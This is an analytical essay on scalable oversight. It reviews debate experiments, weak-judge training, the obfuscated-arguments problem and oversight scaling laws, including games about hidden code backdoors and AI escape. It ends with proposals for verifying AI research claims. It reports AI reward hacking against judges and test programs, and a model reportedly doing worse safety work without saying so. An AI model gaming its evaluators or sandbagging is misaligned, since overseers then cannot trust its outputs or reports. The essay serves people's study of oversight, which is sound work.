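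Suppose both debaters have read a story that the judge has not. In it, a pilot turns her ship around, and the question is whether she did so because of an engine fault or because she no longer believed in the mission. The debater assigned to argue for the engine fault quotes "the warning light came on". A judge who heard only this would probably accept that answer. But the other debater quotes the whole sentence, "The warning light came on, just as she had wired it to." The judge now knows that the pilot faked the fault, without having read the rest of the story. In the next round, the first debater can look for other evidence of engine trouble, and the second can respond.

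In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates of this kind on hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, so the judge could rely on those. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, which argued for one answer. The adviser's answer was wrong half the time.

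| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | Language-model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model preferred. The language-model judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive advisers. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, which is good evidence for the assumption behind debate, at least on these questions.

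But the judges in this experiment were at a disadvantage only because they hadn't read the story. They could understand any passage a debater showed them. A person judging AI research often has a different disadvantage. They can read everything the model has read and still be unable to follow the argument.

### Judges who have the same information

Debate has a less consistent record when the judge can see all the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model acted as judge, deciding whether the answer was correct after seeing all of it and the whole problem. In the most unequal of the five pairings, the debater could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles alone and the judge 12.5 per cent.

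Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, compared with hearing only from the proposer, and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. For example, a critic of a computer program could name an input that made the program fail, so the judge had to trace only that case. Similarly, a reviewer who is given the factors of a number only has to multiply them to check the answer.

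In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less once they had a critique, and tended to report the critic's objection as an opinion. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing, so one independent critique may provide most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

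Human judges are a better guide than AI judges to how people would use debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people with no expertise in ten scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, but did not improve with a single adviser.

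The gain is real, but these judges were still wrong very often, and random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Groups did better. When the researchers combined the weighted votes of several people who had judged the same debate, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Language models that judged the same debates improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. Both started far above the human judges, so they had less room to improve, and they may have learned little from the debates. Adding more model judges did not help significantly.

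The best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two stronger models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3 per cent on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could learn from the conflict. Style can also sway a judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that when people judged detective stories with known culprits, their verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used devices such as jargon, padding and fallacies.

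### Training a model with a debate judge

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers use its verdicts to train a model, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge. AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in its scorers in a similar way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on mathematics problems. They knew the answers but used them for training only in one run, as a benchmark. A weaker model judged the solutions, either alone or after reading a critic's objections.

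Without a critic, the judge's approval rose during training while the share of correct solutions eventually fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 with it, and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 per cent, of the accuracy lost by relying on the weak judge.

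The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on questions without an answer key, developers cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so cannot tell when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In earlier runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default. A short limit is a crude remedy, since some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

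### How oversight declines as the gap grows

All of these experiments compare a judge with a somewhat stronger model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They had language models of many strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured the models' general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. On this scale, a model that leads by 400 points should win about ten votes out of eleven.

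| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimate at this gap, but that estimate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games. The estimates for all four games fall as the gap grows, with debate levelling off near 50 per cent.

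The figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 80 per cent of the time, all three work only 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps from lines fitted to the single games, without running any chains, so their estimates are more reliable as a trend than as predictions for any particular case.

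The games also differed in who benefited from greater ability. In debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters hardly gained. In Backdoor Code, the saboteurs gained more than the inspectors, mainly because weaker models often failed to produce a working fault. Working faults were no harder to spot when a stronger model had written them.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) finds a similar limit in a more scientific setting. It uses model judges to look for solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as narrowing down a number by trial and error when the problem was meant to test analysis. The judges' mistakes are mostly missed shortcuts, because a model overlooks them in problems it could not have solved itself.

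### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate has a deeper weakness that more careful judges would not fix. In the fuller versions of the method, a debater divides a complex claim into smaller ones and the opponent picks one to attack. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. This works if the opponent knows where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described what happens when the opponent does not know, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. The problem had arisen on its own in trial debates.

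Suppose a debater claims that a 200-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible values of its smaller factor into a low, a middle and a high range, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, because a fast test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. But to win, the opponent has to say which range contains the factor, and finding out could take impractically long.

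In this example, the opponent could show the judge the fast test. Most long arguments have no such shortcut, so the judge hears one side present many plausible steps and the other insist that there is a mistake somewhere. The same exchange can happen when the long argument is honest.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part. At each stage the judge checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other, and at the end decides one small claim directly.

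In the prime number example, the estimator has no idea where the factor is, so it gives a probability of 2/3 that the low range is clear. If the low range is clear, the factor must be in one of the other two, so the probability that the middle range is clear is 1/2. If both are clear, the factor must be in the high range, so the probability that the high range is clear is 0. The product is 2/3 × 1/2 × 0 = 0. The estimator has rejected the claim that the number is prime, using consistent probabilities, without saying where the factor is. The prover gains only if it has better estimates than these, and it doesn't know where the factor is either.

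Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that protect it in this way, without using much more computation than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win. Both results depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

The most restrictive condition is that an honest argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the conclusion much. Suppose a claim rests on five independent pieces of evidence and is true if at least three of them hold up. If each has a 90 per cent chance of holding up, the claim has a 99.1 per cent chance of being true, and raising 90 to 95 makes it 99.9. A chain of ten steps that must all be right is much more sensitive, because the same change raises its chance of being right from 35 to 60 per cent. A mathematical proof is a chain of this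 kind, so the protocol is better suited to other fields, where people often have several independent lines of evidence.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even honest ones, because accepting them would also mean accepting false arguments of the same form. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to rely on a model's assurance that a system is safe, but it is less suitable for a scientist who wants to recognise a correct discovery whose supporting argument is unstable.

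Elizabeth Barnes, who had helped to identify the problem, raised this point in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the method. She praised the mathematics but did not think it solved her original examples. She argued that judges could always have protected themselves by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

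He also confirmed that the two models must have similar knowledge and computing power, because a much stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator cannot counter. The protocol can therefore help a weak judge supervise two well-matched strong models, but someone has to supply the second model. It also relies on the judge being right about the small claims, and a consistent bias there would carry through to the conclusion.

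An early version of the theory had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who are now among the paper's co-authors found and fixed the error.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train models with this protocol, using questions about long texts. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can find. But their models had only about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about what larger models would do.

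### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Researchers can also try to narrow the gap between judge and model by teaching people what the model knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this in chess, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without human examples, and became far stronger than any person.

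The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's network. Each concept was a vector, a direction in the numbers that the network computes about a position. They kept a concept only if it was both teachable and new. To test whether it was teachable, they used example positions to teach it to another AI player. To test whether it was new, they checked that it contained information absent from human games. They compared the main patterns in the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with those on human games, and a concept counted as new only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better.

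This is an unusually direct test of novelty, because players have recorded top-level games for a long time. But it only compares the concept with what people have played, and a grandmaster could have considered an idea without ever using it in a recorded game.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of these positions and took a second test, on which all four improved. Schut and colleagues reasonably call the study preliminary, since it had only four players. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. Some of the improvement could also have come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style.

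In these tests, the correct answer was the move AlphaZero preferred, so the scores measure how far the players came to agree with AlphaZero. A system with bad ideas could produce the same improvement. In chess this is only a small worry, because AlphaZero's results show that its moves tend to win. Anyone who doubts a move can also have strong programs play on from the position many times, with and without it, and count the wins. Someone who learns a new concept in biology or AI safety from a model usually has no comparable way to check it, and may become more confident without being better informed.

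### AI research on AI safety

Developers increasingly use AI systems to do AI safety research, and they want to apply the results to the next, more capable models. Two studies from August 2026 show how much it matters whether the results can be measured.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten known failures of language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Public benchmarks already measured these failures. The agents proposed training methods and data that had to reduce each failure without much damage to the model's general abilities.

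The best methods significantly reduced all the targeted failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These extra tests matter because a method can raise the score on one benchmark without fixing the underlying problem.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not help. But the researchers had to produce a method in one attempt, so the comparison does not show that the agents would beat people who could test an idea and revise it. Nobody had to judge whether the agents' ideas were good, because the benchmarks could measure that afterwards.

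People have to choose between research proposals before there are results to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human judges.

Even the 60 per cent score may be partly due to luck. It means about 55 of the 92 pairs, and a model that guessed would do at least that well about once in 26 attempts. If ten models guessed independently, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one reached 55. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models are much better at mathematics and programming than their predecessors, so ability in fields with checkable answers evidently does not guarantee good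 judgement of research.

People disagree with the expert label on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so the label is not a reliable answer key, and a model that disagrees with it may occasionally be right. The experts may also share a mistaken view of which research will succeed, and measuring agreement with them cannot reveal this.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares what AI agents propose with what researchers in the same area go on to do, so its main measure doesn't need expert labels. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, the agents fell well short of the human research communities. They were better at finding the directions that people were pursuing than at turning those directions into concrete approaches. The measure rewards similarity to human choices, so it could penalise a good idea that nobody else had. But in a separate blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings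 to the AI proposals that no human paper resembled.

The same review shows why a weaker judge may struggle with such proposals. The AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected chance of success. A non-specialist judge can assess presentation most easily, but most needs to know how likely a proposal is to succeed.

Mistakes of this kind may do the most harm when nobody notices them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a company that uses AI agents to make the next model safe and to assess whether they have succeeded. The company would notice if the research failed outright, but if the research looks convincing and contains errors that both the people and the agents overlook, the company deploys an unsafe model with confidence. This can happen even if the agents are not hostile. A model may also do worse work without saying so,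 as OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research tasks.

Concentrating on problems that benchmarks can measure is sensible, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks cover the failures that matter. Choosing between proposals requires the same kind of judgement.

### Whether stated confidence helps

A judge who cannot assess an argument might ask the model how sure it is. The answer is useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the claims it gives an 80 per cent chance are true. The judge could then accept the confident claims and send the rest to an expert.

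Models have not earned this trust on new scientific questions. *SciPredict* finds fundamental gaps in the accuracy and calibration of their predictions about recent experiments. Poor calibration is the more serious problem for a judge. A model that is often wrong can still save an expert's time if it reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong, but equal confidence in every answer doesn't help the expert decide what to check.

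People's confidence seems to be more informative, at least after a debate. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were better calibrated after debates than after talking to a single adviser. Carro and colleagues found that the judgements people were most confident about after a debate were more often correct. But when they had copies of the same language model discuss a debate as a group, outnumbered judges who were right abandoned their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had reported more confidence.

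Developers can train a model to report its confidence honestly by scoring its probabilities against what happens. The Brier score, which Guan and Hou used for their estimator, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. If a claim has a 60 per cent chance of being true, a model that gives 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false, or 0.24 on average. A model that gives 90 per cent scores 0.01 or 0.81, or 0.33 on average, so exaggerating its confidence worsens its expected score.

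Training a model to give calibrated confidence requires somebody to find out which of its claims were true. This takes seconds for a programming problem but may take years for a research proposal, and unfunded proposals never receive a score. A model trained only on questions with quick answers may be well calibrated on those but badly calibrated on the slow ones, where judges most need its confidence to be reliable.

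## What the cases have in common and what evidence oversight should require

The table shows what happened when people checked ten claims from the past fifty years. For most of them, the system or the people behind the claim did the first check.

| Claim | First check | What it answered | What it missed | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM finds two new ideas (1976) | Lenat, its author | True, and partly whether it mattered | Ramanujan had one of them in 1915 | Lenat, later |
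| The A-Lab makes 41 new compounds (2023) | Its own X-ray fits | Whether the target could explain the data | Disorder, and decades of earlier reports | Outside chemists, within four months |
| Sakana's kernels run 10 to 100 times faster (2025) | Its own test program | Nothing reliably | Kernels that skipped the work | Users on X, in about a day |
| The co-scientist matches an unpublished finding (2025) | The biologists who had made the finding | True, for the central idea | How much was already in print | Outside readers, after the announcement |
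| The AI Scientist labels 12 ideas as new (2025) | Its own literature search | Nothing reliably | Papers that used the same name | The researchers testing it |
| AlphaEvolve is first to 48 multiplications (2025) | An exact calculation | True | Kaporin's scheme of 2024 | Other mathematicians, within weeks |
| GPT-5 solves ten unsolved Erdős problems (2025) | Mathematicians who read the papers it found | True | The post called solved problems unsolved | Bloom, soon after the post |
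| OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts (2026) | Lean, for about 42 per cent | True, for whatever the code states | About 38 Lean files omit the main theorem | Buzzard, after five weeks |
| Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Several proof checkers, in about a day | True and faithfully stated | Why it is true | Everyone, from the start |
| Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in cryptography (2026) | Government agencies | Valid and new, on one agency's word | Unknown | Nobody outside can look |

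### Truth before novelty

In six of these cases, the problem concerned earlier work. A computer could confirm AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications almost instantly, but mathematicians took weeks to point out Kaporin's earlier scheme. Checking novelty took longer because it requires comparing a scheme with everything anyone has published, in any language and under any name, whereas checking that a scheme works requires only the scheme itself.

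A public register of AI work on the Erdős problems gives a rough idea of how often an answer that looks new turns out to have a precedent. *From Solvers to Research* reports that, up to 30 June 2026, the register listed 57 problems on which an AI system had worked with little human involvement and nobody had found comparable literature. For another 24, people had found such literature afterwards. So about 30 per cent of the answers that once looked new had a precedent, and for these 81 problems the share can only grow as people keep looking. The figure is rough because the register is selective and includes partial and incorrect answers.

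Outsiders found most of the errors, and they could do so because Sakana had released its kernels, the A-Lab its structure files and OpenAI its Lean code. A developer that publishes only a summary will face fewer corrections and may therefore look more reliable, so the number of corrections is a bad way to compare developers.

Several announcements also came before the results had been checked. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) complains of results that appear in press releases and blog posts "on market timelines", before mathematicians can evaluate them. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that the Riemann proof came out a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, although Alpöge rejects the cynical interpretation. The timing did little harm because the evidence came with the announcement. The Clay Mathematics Institute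 was more cautious about Navier–Stokes, calling the problem "apparently" settled three days after OpenAI's announcement and saying that it would take its time over evaluation and credit.

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a share p of the claims that reach a check are true, and the check accepts true claims at a rate s and false ones at a rate f. The share of accepted claims that are true is then

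ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a check accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. If half of 1,000 claims are true, it accepts 450 true claims and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of what it accepts is true. If only 2 per cent are true, the same check accepts 18 of the 20 true claims and 49 of the 980 false ones, so only 27 per cent of what it accepts is true. A referee who has learned to trust the check on careful submissions from colleagues can therefore badly misjudge what its acceptance means for a large number of machine-written ones.

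In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calls this share a precision ceiling, because drawing more answers from the same model on the same problem can't raise the chance of choosing a correct one above it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses a version of the formula to show that the weaker a model is, the more of its accepted solutions are wrong.

Google's run on 700 Erdős problems shows how low the share can be in practice. Of the 200 graded answers that the agent's own checker had passed, 63 (32 per cent) were technically correct. If the agent gave at most one answer per problem, no more than 637 answers were wrong, and the checker passed at least 137 of those, so its false acceptance rate was at least 21 per cent. Readers can calculate this bound because the team reported how many problems it had tried. If the team had published only the successes, nobody could have estimated p or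 f.

### More judges and more attempts

When one judge is unreliable, asking several helps if they make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

A majority vote can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose that one answer in ten is right and that a judge accepts every right answer. A fifth of the wrong answers are plausible enough to fool a judge 70 per cent of the time, and the rest never fool one. With one judge, 44 per cent of accepted answers are right. With a majority vote of three, the plausible wrong answers pass 78 per cent of the time, and the share drops to 41 per cent. If all three judges have to accept, it rises to 62 per cent. A vote lowers the share whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a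 larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found that majority votes by real judges lowered the share on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

Repeated attempts do more damage. Imagine a system that can solve 50 of 100 problems, with a 50 per cent chance on each attempt, and can never solve the other 50. The check accepts every correct solution and 5 per cent of wrong ones. The system keeps trying each problem until something passes or it runs out of attempts. On average, this happens:

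| Attempts allowed | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 87% |
| 4 | 45 | 12 | 80% |
| 20 | 48 | 34 | 58% |

After the first few attempts, nearly all the rest are on problems the system cannot solve, where every acceptance is a mistake. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes rerunning a randomised check on the same claim from trying new claims until one passes. Rerunning the check can catch an error that an earlier run missed by chance. Trying new claims is a form of search, and the guarantees for repeated checks don't cover it.

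*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on programming problems. Models kept trying until a program passed a short set of tests, and the researchers then used a much longer set to find the wrong programs that had got through. They counted a correct program as worth 1 and gave wrong ones a penalty between 0 and 8. With any penalty above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and it could be zero for weak models and heavy penalties.

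The imaginary system behaves the same way. If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, four attempts are best. If it does eight times as much harm, even one attempt is worse than none, since 25 − 8 × 3.75 = −5.

### How much certainty an action needs

The same reasoning gives a rule for when to act. If acting on a true claim gains B and acting on a false one loses C, then acting produces a net gain on average when the share of true claims is above C/(B + C). This threshold is 50 per cent when B and C are equal, 89 per cent when C is eight times B, and 99 per cent when C is 99 times B.

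In the batch where 2 per cent of claims are true, 27 per cent of the claims that pass one check are true. That is enough for a chemist choosing recipes to try, because little is lost when a recipe fails. The share rises to 87 per cent with two independent checks of the same quality, and to 99 per cent with three. Each extra check also rejects some true claims. Of the 20 true claims in the batch, about 18 pass one check, 16 pass two and 15 pass all three.

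These figures hold only if the checks are independent. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns that in its own method for economic theory, the proposer and the verifier may share a flawed lemma. If they do, surviving another round adds little evidence for a claim. The method also used simulations with a single random seed, which can confirm a claim by luck.

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) proposes thresholds for AI scientists too. People would trust a system as they trust a co-author only if it met every standard set for its field, including getting the right result and being honest about its limits. Otherwise, they would use it only as a tool. This seems sensible, provided the thresholds also depend on how people intend to use the results. A system good enough to suggest yeast experiments may not be good enough to choose a patient's treatment.

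Some actions, such as moving to post-quantum cryptography, are worth taking even on weak evidence. Anthropic says that it and OpenAI plan to finish moving their critical systems before the rest.

### What developers should have to show

Whoever makes the claim should settle its wording before the search begins. Adam's designers did this for yeast genes, and Mathlib had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had a proof. On Xena, Buzzard mentions a draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. Mathematicians can read those lines now, while nobody has a proof that depends on one reading of them. They have good reason to, because one audit of five Lean benchmarks, described in *From Solvers to Research*, mechanically confirmed 398 faults, including false theorems and theorems that cover no cases.

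Developers should also report every attempt. *From Solvers to Research* cites audits which found that many evaluations of AI agents leave out failed or skipped runs, and that counting differently can materially change the scores. The survey's own checklist includes reporting the problems attempted, the failures, the exclusions and the total used to calculate any percentage. A developer could still choose the list of problems afterwards. Publishing a dated list before the run, or lodging it with someone else, would prevent this with almost no extra work.

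Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, goes further and argues that many reports of AI discovery are not yet scientific claims, because nobody could show them to be wrong. Outsiders can't search the training data for an earlier version of the result. Companies update their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Reports leave out the failed attempts and the conversation between the researchers and the model, and they seldom compare the result with what the same people could have done in the same time without AI.

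Mossel wants the training code, the model itself, the full log of prompts and responses, and the training data in searchable form to be published. No closed model meets these demands, and neither does the Riemann proof, even though anyone with a large enough computer can check it. The demands are reasonable for a claim about what a model can do, such as that it reasoned its way to a result unaided, but unnecessary for a claim that a theorem is true. Companies could partly meet them by letting outsiders search the training data without handing it over. But Mossel notes that the same idea may appear there in other words or another language, so a search that found nothing would prove little.

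In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) more modestly asks mathematicians to provide the model's version, the prompts, the software that guided the model and a formal proof. Boldt's favourite example is OpenAI's proof about covering networks with loops. The company published the full two-page prompt, which told separate agents to try different approaches and others to look for errors. Other mathematicians can learn from the prompt even if they don't care about networks. A model won't give the same answer every time, but people can run the prompt repeatedly and compare the results, much as chemists repeat a reaction that doesn't always work.

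Full transcripts are harder to use. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models produce, while working on Navier–Stokes. At three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 700 years to read them. Developers should still keep the transcripts, because a program can search them for a disputed paper or phrase. Readers also need a short account of who decided what. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) suggest describing the AI's part separately for choosing the problem, solving it, checking the work and writing it up. They also suggest reporting checks of arguments separately from checks of numerical computations, since a sound argument can rest on a faulty calculation.

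Anyone who replicates a result should publish instructions for repeating the check. Rubinstein checked the Riemann proof on his university's servers, then published the scripts and a dated log that includes the problems he ran into. Someone who distrusts the result can rerun the scripts without asking him or Anthropic.

For claims about a system's general ability, the best evidence is a prospective test, in which nobody knows the answer when the system commits to it. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that a system may look up an answer that is already known, while nobody can grade its answer to a question that is still open. A prospective test avoids both problems when an experiment will supply the answer later. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that the only lasting protection against contamination is to keep building tests from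 material newer than the model, and King also calls for prospective evaluation. Adam's experiments worked this way in 2009. A developer today could register a few hundred predictions about experiments already under way and have someone else publish the score.

The evidence needed depends on the kind of claim and on what people will do with it:

| Type of claim | Before publishing it as provisional | Before relying on it where mistakes are costly |
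|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A fixed statement, with a formal proof or a list of what nobody has checked | Several separately written checkers, and people who have read the statement |
| Faster program or better construction | Code that anyone can run | Tests that the search never used, written by someone else |
| New material | Raw measurements, and a search for known compounds that fit them | A second laboratory, with a method that can tell the alternatives apart |
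| Drug or biological mechanism | All candidates tested, including failures | Replication, followed by the usual trials |
| Research proposal or safety argument | The argument with its critics' objections | Outside experts, and a trial that people can reverse |
| Finding too dangerous to publish | A dated commitment | A report by named reviewers on what they checked |

Any result presented as new should also come with a literature search and a list of where the searchers looked. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to state when they could not trace the sources of an idea. Such a statement is more useful than just an assurance that the idea is new.

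### Whether the burden is too heavy

Meeting these requirements takes time, and delay can do harm. If a drug works, patients go without it while laboratories repeat the experiment, and a stricter check will reject some drugs that work. These harms are serious, but most of these requirements add little to them. Logs, prompts and counts already exist when the work ends. Developers can publish provisional results immediately if they label them as provisional, and only risky uses have to wait. A thorough literature search can be a burden, as Google's team found with the Erdős problems, but if developers skip it, readers have to do it themselves.

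False claims cause delays too. Cornelio and colleagues write that scientists wasted years and resources on reports of arsenic-based life. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams claimed to have confirmed an effect Einstein predicted, but his measurements and assumptions were flawed. Critics cited the mistake against Einstein for decades.

A few proposals would hold back good results for little gain. Boldt says that authors must take full responsibility for correctness and that this requires a complete understanding of every argument. Nobody could have published the Riemann proof in November under that rule, because Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it. The rule makes sense for a manuscript that only people can check. But an author can take responsibility for correctness without complete understanding when several proof checkers have accepted the code and experts have read the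 statement. An explanation of the proof is still worth demanding, but it can come later.

Another danger is that only rich laboratories could comply. Buzzard could not compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent him a machine. The Leiden Declaration states that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument, and it raises concern about researchers who lack access to the new tools. The danger depends on what the rules require people to repeat. Hardly anyone outside a few companies could afford to rerun 10,000 agents for 88 hours, but many people can check the resulting proof. Rules should therefore concentrate on results that others can check cheaply. Mossel's demands would favour some smaller groups, because a university team that uses an open model can publish its weights and logs, while a large company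 may refuse.

Others object that these rules ask more of AI than of people. Boldt's better reply is that referees need protection from a flood of quickly written papers. Someone who generates a thousand proofs overnight and submits whichever ones pass a check will get more false ones past it than someone who spends a year on a single proof. Boldt also argues that people who report AI results have put in less effort than their colleagues, so it is fair to ask them for stronger evidence, but effort has no bearing on whether a proof is valid. The evidence required should depend on the number of attempts, whoever makes them. A human chemist who tries hundreds of drug combinations until one looks promising should also tell readers how many were tried.

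Disclosure can also penalize honest authors. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) observes that if mathematicians think less of a theorem because AI helped, and can't detect hidden help, authors have a reason to hide it. It recommends judging theorems mainly by the usual standards, such as correctness and novelty. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls covert use the scenario to avoid "at all costs". Journals could reduce the incentive to hide AI use by asking every author for precise references and, where feasible, a formal proof. They could also use disclosure to decide what referees should examine, not how much the theorem is worth. Some authors will still hide their use of AI, and no one has a reliable way to detect it.

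### Who should pay

The developer should pay for most of the checking. It decides how many claims to release, holds the logs and gains the publicity. A developer that gets checking for free has little reason to filter its output first. Paying specialists to read the roughly 420 October manuscripts without Lean proofs would cost OpenAI about $1.3 million, at one week per manuscript and an assumed $3,000 a week.

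But developers should not choose the reviewers they pay for. A mathematician who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to judge its results leniently. AGMAI's proposal that independent institutions distribute the money addresses much of this conflict of interest. Borrowed equipment matters less if other people can repeat the check elsewhere, as Rubinstein did for the Riemann proof.

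Universities and small companies that use someone else's model can't always pay for specialists or large machines. The Leiden Declaration calls for public computing and for research laboratories financially independent of industry. Both could be used to run checks for organizations that can't afford their own. Governments should also pay to review findings that are too dangerous to publish, since the public bears the risk if an agency accepts a company's assessment without testing it.
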